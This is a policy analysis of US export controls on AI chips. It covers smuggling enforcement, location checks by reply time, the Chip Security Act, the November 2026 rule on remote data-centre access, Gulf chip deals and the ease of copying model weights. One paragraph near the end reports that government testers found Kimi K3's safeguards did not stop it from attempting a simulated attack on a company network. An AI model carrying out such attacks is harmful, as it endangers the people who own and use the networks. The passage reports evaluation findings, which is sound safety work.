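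Whatever the investigators find, the affair exposes a weakness in the controls. Three years after Megaspeed began importing chips, the public still has no agreed account of where 50,000 of them are.

### Inspectors and fines

BIS can send officers to check in person where exported chips are. Its export control officers made more than 1,400 checks on end users in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, but there were only 11 such officers abroad in 2025, according to an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published. At that staffing level, each officer would have to make about 127 checks a year, or one every two working days, and these cover everything BIS controls, not just chips. One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*.

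Staffing has grown, though not by much. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, and that its resources were "spread too thin". He asked for 669 positions, 65 officials overseas and a rise in the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million. Agencies have an incentive to say they need more money, but the ratio of officers to checks supports his claim.

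Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. The Super Micro indictment alleges that Sun helped set out dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends reserving site visits for high-risk exports because they take so much labour. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage.

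Fines are a further weakness. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), who runs enforcement at BIS, says in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that this is too low to deter violations, and a rough calculation supports him. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so $10 million worth of servers might bring a gross profit of $5 million to $10 million. If a quarter of such deals led to the maximum fine of $20 million, the average fine per deal would be $5 million, no more than the low end of the profit range.

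The calculation leaves out prison and confiscation, which probably worry individuals more. It also assumes the smuggler can pay. BIS collected the statutory maximum of $252 million from Applied Materials, a large chip equipment maker, but Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets.

Paying for information is a cheaper way to find cases. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it at that point.

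### Measuring distance by reply time

A chip can also help show where it is. Recent Nvidia processors contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half the time counts towards the distance:

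greatest distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Network detours and the chip's processing time delay the reply, which raises the distance limit but never puts the chip outside it. Because part of the route may be by radio, a more cautious calculation would use the speed of light through air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, giving a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

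Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in nearby Johor. A reply within 3 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away if the signal travels by fibre, or 450 kilometres under the more cautious assumption that it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. China's nearest coast is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least about 26 milliseconds by fibre.

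The test can confirm that a chip is near but not that it is far away, because a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected data centre in Johor. Using several landmarks in different places helps, because the chip must lie within all of their circles. Chips in places close to China are still difficult to check. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply well within 2 milliseconds to rule China out.

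A good reply also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A firm in Beijing could rent the chip over the internet without moving it from where it should be. A chip in a crate cannot reply, so Avellar notes that the method offers little during shipping and storage. A missing reply may be due to diversion, a power cut or the owner having retired the machine. Avellar suggests using reply times as a first alarm and sending an inspector when something looks odd.

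In the Megaspeed case, that combination would have given Nvidia a list of the specific chips that never responded, instead of a gap between two totals.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location methods brittle and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports these methods. It acknowledges that software is easier to fool than hardware protections, but argues that anyone filling a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive for large operations, which account for most of the alleged smuggling volume, but less so for a dealer with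 a few dozen chips.

Engineers have proposed other checks. One, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, describes chips that regularly confirm that their neighbours are still beside them, so that a thief would have to move the whole group together. More ambitious designs would count a chip's operations and stop it at a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most useful for policing a treaty are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Most chips already in use would lack it.

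### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported advanced chips stay where they should be.

The bill lets companies choose how to check where chips are. A July 2025 text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts regular on-site audits, certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, or checks by a landmark server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to build in tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

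The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had put the Act and two other measures on chip exports into its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final text. It was not yet law, since Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but Eastland points out that Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

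Nvidia had long resisted built-in controls. In August 2025 it said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Taipei Times (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way past a system's security, and the worry is that criminals or foreign spies would eventually find any that Nvidia built for the US government. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Another trade association argues in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that foreign customers would trust American technology less, especially if companies had to report what their customers were running.

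The security objection is much stronger against an off switch than against a location check. A landmark server needs only a signed reply from the chip and doesn't have to send it commands, and the check doesn't have to be secret. The software still has to be secure, and customers have to trust whoever updates it, but they already rely on Nvidia for that.

Recent evidence weakens the claim that the method is unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. He says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But by then the company had built much of what the bill asks for. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional program that would estimate a chip's location from reply delays, and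 in December 2025 Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence software, which can identify the country a chip is in.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia said it would require some cloud firms outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence and would visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, a small number given that Megaspeed alone imported 136,000. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

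China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 over whether tracking features could give the United States a hidden way into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoor, and no public evidence contradicts the denial. But Chinese buyers cannot easily verify it, and American politicians have given them more reason to doubt it. Foster told Reuters in 2025 (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*) that he wanted to prevent chips from starting without a valid licence. The Chip Security Act would only locate chips, but he plans to propose the stricter scheme in 2027. If Washington then declined to renew a chip's licence, the chip would stop working, which is close to what the Chinese regulator says it fears.

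## Owning a data centre and using one

An AI chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used entirely by a company in a third. A location check like the one in the Chip Security Act establishes only where the chip is.

The hypothetical sale to Johor in the first section was easy to judge because the buyer's parent was in Beijing. Suppose instead that a Singaporean company buys the same two hundred servers, puts them in the same place and rents them to a Chinese company whose engineers use them from Hangzhou. Something similar has apparently happened. According to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba at a Johor data centre of the Malaysian group YTL. Malaysian agencies were still looking into Speedmatrix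 in late November.

### Who can switch the chips off

| Party | In the example | What it can do | Law that binds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Malaysia | Cut the power, seize the servers, stop them leaving | Its own |
| Owner | Singaporean company | End the rental, sell or move the servers | Singaporean and Malaysian law, US export rules |
| Operator | Malaysian subsidiary | Close one customer's account, unplug a server | Malaysian law, US export rules |
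| Remote user | Chinese company | Start and stop its own work, copy the results home | Chinese law and the rental contract |

Malaysia can cut a data centre's power without anyone's consent, but that cuts off every customer in the building. The operator can shut out one customer in seconds without affecting the rest. Often a separate landlord, called a colocation operator, supplies the space, electricity and cooling for other companies' servers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) points out that such landlords may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

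The United States is not in the table because it cannot switch the servers off. Its export rules still apply to the chips in Johor, so it can punish the companies involved or refuse them more chips, but the servers keep running in the meantime. In late November it put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List, which mainly restricts what others may send them. On instructions from Malaysia's trade ministry, data centres were then told not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). If operators follow that instruction, it will affect chips that are already installed. Washington could affect those chips quickly only because Malaysia cooperated.

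Malaysia has its own controls under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, and in July 2025 it began requiring permits for high-performance US AI chips entering or leaving the country, as Wong reported in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. But no rule had required data centres to disclose who their customers were, and most had promised their customers confidentiality. In November 2026 the trade ministry still had no details of which Chinese companies were renting chips in the country. The government plans to make data centres report their chip imports and electricity use, and expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

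### The gap before November 2026

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning is that an export is a movement of goods, software or technology, and a customer who sends in data and gets back an answer receives none of these. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Johor without one.

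BIS narrowed the gap a little in May 2025. It warned that supplying chips to a data centre anywhere to train models for companies headquartered in China was a sign of possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that a foreign company doing such training could be added to the Entity List if the model could support those uses (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Sellers could still supply the chips if they were satisfied that the customer only wanted something like a shopping assistant.

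### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of the chips that those companies can use. The rule does not make renting an export. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

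If each of the two hundred Johor servers holds eight H100s, the 1,600 chips have a total score of about 25 million. The Chinese company can rent nearly half of them before the limit applies.

The owner cannot avoid the limit by putting half the servers in another town. BIS counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. Unconnected sites count separately, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 750 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres. To train one large model across them at a reasonable speed, it would have to connect them, which would probably make them linked. But it could run a separate experiment at each site, or use them all to answer requests from the public.

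The rule uses the same headquarters test as the shipment rule. It also covers computing "for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, this includes computing by a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. BIS also expects the exporter to find out whether persons in the restricted places own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly.

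Legal commentators disagree on what happens if the data centre will not answer. Holland & Knight says BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, while The National Law Review treats the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. In either case, a careful exporter would not ship.

A licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If the Johor data centre opens with German customers and later replaces them with a Chinese one, whoever makes the change, whether owner, operator or someone else, needs authorisation from BIS, even though no server has moved. American officials may never learn of the change. The exporter has to warn the buyer of this requirement at the time of sale, but the warning is useful only if the buyer wants to keep buying American chips.

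Data centres that already served restricted companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The 90 days apply only to these existing services. Shipments already on their way get 30 days, and the rule has applied to other new shipments since the first day. A data centre that ignores the deadline therefore puts its future chip orders at risk more than the chips it already has, so the threat is weak for an owner with no plans to expand. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS has not defined the "significant volume" of existing service that triggers the duty, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. It is also unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days end.

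### The exception for recommender systems

A Chinese company may rent any number of chips abroad if the sender files a report with BIS and the company uses the chips only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and posts. Online shops and social media companies run these systems on a huge scale. The definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

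The distinction is clearly defined but hard to check. An H100 can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight, and nobody outside the building could tell. The word "exclusively" in the definition makes the overnight training illegal, but BIS would need the operator's records to prove it happened. A large recommender business also gives a company a good reason to have far more than 758 chips in one place.

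### The added countries

AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, and this requirement is separate from the limit on remote use. The Singaporean company in the example would need a licence even if all its customers were Malaysian schools. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, but the limit on Chinese customers still applies to them.

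This exemption favours American operators. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand in the country to shift towards US-based customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with the rule even before it took effect (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He had some reason to do so, because data centres have brought Malaysia nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 and the Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

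The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is sometimes listed with the five but has better terms. Most chip shipments there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, and approved buyers need none. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that these privileges do not override the new data-centre control. An Emirati company that can otherwise buy chips freely can therefore still need a licence if it plans to rent a thousand of them to Alibaba.

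### Was it legal before?

BIS claims in the introduction to the rule that much of this renting was already illegal. It now says that the October 2023 licence requirement for chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered shipments to a data centre where such an entity was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half the computing capacity. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

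Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and Wiley Rein write that export controls did not bar data centres from providing such access before November. Other official statements are also hard to reconcile with BIS's position. The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and called remote access a loophole that China had exploited for years, a term not usually used for conduct that was already forbidden. BIS would also have had less need to warn in May 2025 about the narrower set of military uses if the 2023 wording had covered any data centre that worked mainly for a Chinese company.

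BIS can answer that the 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the service of computing, whereas the 2023 control concerns the shipment of hardware. It can consistently hold both that renting out a chip is not an export and that shipping 1,600 chips to Johor to fill one Chinese company's order is an export "for" that company. That is a fair reading of the wording, but it is hard to see how an exporter in 2024 could have known that the dividing line was 50 per cent.

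BIS's line for past shipments is half of a data centre's capacity, which is 800 chips in the Johor data centre. A Chinese company that rented 780 chips there in 2025 would have been under that line but would be over the new limit of about 758. In a data centre ten times as large, it could have rented 7,000 chips without being the primary user. The new limit is better designed in this respect because it depends on how much computing the restricted companies get, not on the data centre's capacity.

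### What 758 chips can do

A limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 758 H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,830 each. TechCrunch's estimate, quoted by The Vanguard USA, was 750. The same limit allows only 222 of Nvidia's B300s, which have a TPP of 54,000 each.

The limit is on capacity at any one time, so what a customer can do with it depends on how long it rents. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Suppose that the chips achieve 40 per cent of this in practice. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the total is

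758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The 90-day total is roughly a ninth of that. At that rate, a customer would have to keep the chips for a little over two years to match GPT-4's training run, and for more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

A skilled developer can now get more from the same number of operations than OpenAI did with GPT-4. DeepSeek reported training V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 758 chips that would take about five months. The figure excludes experiments before the final run, and V3 dates from December 2024, so a company limited to one such cluster would fall well behind the leaders. It could still produce a good model, or adapt an existing open-weight model in much less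 time.

The chips would be even more useful for running finished models. 758 chips would serve almost 23,000 people at once, even if each chip served only 30. That is about a tenth of the arithmetic limit per chip worked out earlier for a model of 70 billion weights.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated aim of hindering restricted companies from using US chips "to train advanced Super Intelligence (SI) models". The limit fits that aim fairly well, because it blocks a leading developer's main training run but leaves room for university research, small companies and modest public services. The rule also leaves a gap at the lower end, because it covers only chips and computers under 3A090 and 4A090. The H20 falls below their thresholds, so a data centre outside China could apparently rent out any number of H20s, which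 are good at running finished models.

The limit is very small by industry standards. With their servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt. Malaysia has approved 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 each. An operator that depends on one large Chinese AI customer has to get a licence or find other customers, because slightly reducing the contract would not keep it under the limit.

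### From country tiers to agreements with the Gulf

The November rule controls who uses the chips. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would mainly have controlled where they stood. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, could buy almost none.
- Everyone else, including Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, had a quota. The basic allowance for each country was 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s.

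Data-centre companies that met security conditions could apply for more. Those from the United States and its closest allies could build in many countries, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the first tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The plan would have kept most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries, whatever individual customers offered to pay.

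The Trump administration made separate agreements instead. During the president's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Emirati government presented plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for 3.6 million chips, roughly 70 times the basic allowance under the Diffusion Rule. In return, the UAE agreed to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

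In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close US allies, but it kept the licence requirement for AI chips except for Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies, and eight American technology companies and their subsidiaries. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. The two Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. Saudi Arabia remains in a group whose buyers need licences, though BIS presumes it will grant them.

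A quota in a published rule is the same for Poland as for the UAE and leaves little to negotiate. An agreement with named buyers and an expiry date gives Washington a renewal to offer every year or two. It also gives the host a reason to seek better terms at each renewal, and other countries a reason to ask for what the UAE got.

### More control, or a hostage?

Supporters of building data centres abroad argue that it extends American control. The chips stay under US export rules wherever they are. If an American company runs the data centre, its managers have to obey US law, including orders that the US government could not give to a foreign operator. The host also depends on American companies for repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips. A country that the United States turns away might buy from Huawei, though not soon, since Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China.

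However, the host country has physical control of the chips. Its police can enter the building, and no US agency can switch the servers off remotely. In a serious dispute, the host could seize the servers and use them itself. More plausibly, it could delay permits, raise the price of electricity or ask for a share of the capacity. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity, so the host could seize or disrupt a 5-gigawatt complex that cost at least $250 billion.

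Whoever owns the chips stands to lose that money. If an Emirati company owns them, most of the capital at risk is Emirati, and a US decision to withhold updates and replacements would hurt the UAE more than anyone. If American tenants own them, the UAE has their property on its territory. The same building can therefore give leverage to either government, and reports of a new "campus" rarely describe how ownership is divided.

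The supplier's position improves with time. The TPP of Nvidia's best chips more than tripled in roughly three years, so a government that seized a data centre and lost access to new chips would soon own an outdated one. That might be good enough for a state that only wanted to run finished models for its own army and ministries.

A host government also has less leverage over a company that can do without the data centre. The Diffusion Rule's 7 per cent limit reduced this leverage, whether or not its drafters intended it to. Using the formula from the section on chokepoints with s at 3, losing 7 per cent of supply raises costs by about 4 per cent. The increase would be smaller in this case, because computing in one country is a closer substitute for computing in another than that value of s implies. A company with spare capacity elsewhere could therefore refuse the host's demands. The two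 governments have published no such limit for the agreements with the Gulf.

On balance, the argument for control is convincing for American-run data centres that hold a modest share of their owner's capacity. It weakens as the data centre grows, because the owner has more to lose and the host becomes more important to it.

### Power cuts and drones

A data centre needs electricity constantly and has only limited reserves on site, so whoever controls the grid can shut it down. In Malaysia, 12.3 gigawatts of planned capacity had secured a power supply by November 2026, according to Kenanga. A government that allocates grid connections can slow down a project without any rule about chips.

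The war with Iran showed that a data centre can be closed without the agreement of its host or its owner. On 1 March 2026 drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed this on its status page, which Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) quotes. Fires broke out, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions.

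Iran's intentions are less certain. It was unclear from the first reports whether the drones had been aimed at the data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS declined to comment on the claim. An air force contractor said classified government work at the levels in question stayed in facilities in the United States, though contractors' data might have been affected.

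AWS divides each of its regions into several zones with separate buildings and power, so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. In September, six months later, AWS said that it could not restart several of the sites (Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026)). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently. The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that month that repairs were under way, with no completion date, and that the damaged sites were still mostly offline.

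These were ordinary cloud data centres. A complex for AI is larger, easier to hit and far more expensive, and the planned one in the UAE would be within 200 miles of Iran. Aaron Bartnick, a White House technology official under President Biden, told the Journal that the Gulf states had offered capital, cheap energy and easy construction, and that the war had "flipped a lot of that math on its head". The two governments had announced OpenAI as the first tenant, with a fifth of the capacity, but people the Journal spoke to said it had not signed a lease by September. They did not say the war was the reason. Emirati officials have suggested building underground and placing drone defences nearby, which would both raise the cost.

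Most AWS customers could move elsewhere. AWS told them to switch to other regions, and the UAE let some organisations move data abroad that it normally requires them to keep in the country. A developer that trained its models in Abu Dhabi could also copy its files out, but it would then have to find tens of thousands of idle chips in another country.

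## Why model weights escape a chokepoint

A developer that has to leave a data centre can copy its model's weights to another country in an afternoon, but it may have to leave the chips behind. Two economic terms help explain why this matters. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. A loaf of bread is both, while a lighthouse beam is neither, because all passing ships can use it at once and the keeper cannot hide it from particular ships.

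An AI chip is a rival good, meaning that a chip sent to Shenzhen can't also be used by a buyer in Texas. But if someone copies a file of model weights from Texas to Shenzhen, both places have the whole model.

| Good | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Yes | Yes, until the seller delivers it |
| Rented computing time | Yes | Yes, if the owner checks its customers |
| Secret weights | No | Yes, while they stay secret |
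| Published weights | No | Only on paper, through a licence |

Licence terms can be mild. Willison (2026) recounts in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI let anyone use its earlier model, Kimi K2, and only required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Even a stricter licence would depend on users obeying it.

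Once weights have left their owner's hands, a government that wants to control them faces three problems that it does not have with chips:

- There is no shortage. A smuggler has to buy every chip and take it out of someone else's supply, which is partly why smuggled chips cost up to twice the manufacturer's price. Anyone with one copy of the weights can supply everybody else.
- There is no inspection at a border. A customs officer can open a crate of servers. Weights cross borders as encrypted data in the same cables as films and bank records.
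- There is no recall. Police who seize a chip have taken it out of use, but deleting one copy of a file has no effect on the others. In early 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta never got them back.

Enforcement against chip smuggling can partly succeed, because every intercepted shipment leaves the buyer with fewer chips. To keep model weights secret, however, a developer has to stop every attempt at theft. If it has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of stopping 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

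Published weights therefore fail the second condition for a chokepoint, because nobody can cut off the flow. Secret weights can meet it, but whether withholding them denies a rival anything important depends on how good the published alternatives are.

### What a copy of Kimi K3 costs to run

Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's technical description, gives a total of 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot used a format with about 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight:

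2.8 × 10¹² weights × 4 bits = 1.12 × 10¹³ bits, or 1.4 terabytes

A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is common between data centres, carries this in 1,120 seconds. The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison. Formats of this kind store an extra scaling number for each small group of weights, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

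| | At exactly 4 bits per weight | Actual download |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |
| Time at 10 gigabits a second | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Time at 100 megabits a second | 31 hours | 35 hours |
| Chips with 80 GB of memory needed to hold it | 18 | 20 |

Copying is nearly free until the last row. K3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning it is divided into 896 parts and uses only 16 of them, plus some shared ones, for each piece of text, or 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. But the next piece may need different experts, so the chips have to keep all of them in memory to answer at a good speed. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, estimates that this takes 12 to 16 Nvidia H200 chips and costs 100 to 200 million yen, very roughly $1 million. The lower chip count fits the file's size, because an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and twelve of them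 can just hold the file.

That is too much for most individuals but affordable for a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group. It is also far less than the cost of training, which anyone who copies a trained model avoids. At 40 per cent of their full speed, twenty H100s would need about 400 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

The copier still has to pay for inference, and that cost grows with use. For each piece of text, K3 performs about two operations per active weight, or 208 billion. An H100 could manage at most about 9,500 pieces a second at that rate. Suppose that it achieves roughly a tenth of this, 1,000 pieces, and that each user, whether a person or an automated agent, needs 50 pieces a second. Then

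users at once = number of chips × 1,000 / 50

which comes to 20 users per chip.

| Chips | Users at once |
|---|---|
| 20, enough for one copy | 400 |
| 758, the limit in the rule of November 2026 | about 15,000 |
| 660,000, Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | about 13 million |

The assumptions could easily be several times too high or too low. It is more certain that a country with half as many chips can serve about half as many users. Controlling chips therefore limits how widely a rival can use copied weights, for instance whether it can put an AI assistant in every office or run millions of agents at once. It also slows any research that needs the model to produce huge amounts of text.

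It does much less about uses that need only a few hundred agents. British and American government institutes tested K3 on a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The low success rate is not very reassuring, because a single set of twenty chips can make hundreds of attempts at once.

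The thresholds for controlled chips don't prevent this either. The file fits on seventeen H20s, which have 96 gigabytes each and fall below the thresholds, or on thirteen of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which have 128 gigabytes each.

Producing answers of a given quality also takes less hardware every year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which alone would only have halved the cost over that time. Most of the saving must have come from smaller models, better software and lower prices. The need for chips therefore limits the use of copied weights most for the newest and largest models, and this limit weakens as smaller models catch up with them.

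Gomes argues that no single country can contain published weights and that governments should put controls in the chips that run them. These chips could certify what they are running, and a cap would apply to large jobs without a certificate. The inference arithmetic supports this approach for services with thousands of chips but less well for small installations, and the chips already in use lack the necessary features. Gomes also acknowledges that people can now run capable small models on ordinary computers, where a cap designed for data centres would have no effect.

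### ECCN 4E091

The United States tried to control weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations to the control list as ECCN 4E091. A US company could still let foreign customers use such a model over the internet, but it needed a licence or an exception to send the weights abroad.

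BIS wrote that thieves could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, and that a single diversion would be hard to undo. It saw a reason to control weights because a rival without them would need thousands of advanced chips to produce its own, so controls on weights and chips would support each other. BIS based its threshold on the number of training operations, as a stand-in for capability, and said it would consider better measures when they became available. It did not control models below the threshold because copies of them were already all over the world.

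BIS would refuse licences by default outside the United States and 18 close allies. Companies headquartered in those countries could use an exception to store weights anywhere except Macau and Group D:5 countries, if they met security conditions. BIS wanted American developers to be able to serve foreign customers from nearby data centres.

The rule also covered foreign models. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule that treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. If the data centre contained controlled chips, the weights of a large enough model trained there were subject to US law, even if neither the developer nor the building had any connection to the United States. The weights would still be covered after further training on other chips.

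The controls had two exemptions. The first covered published weights. The second covered unpublished weights made by training a published model further, as long as the extra training stayed below an allowance. The allowance was the higher of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If matching the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the allowance would be 5 × 10²⁵.

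The second exemption covered closed models trained with fewer operations than the same benchmark. In the example, every closed model below 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have been exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was available for free.

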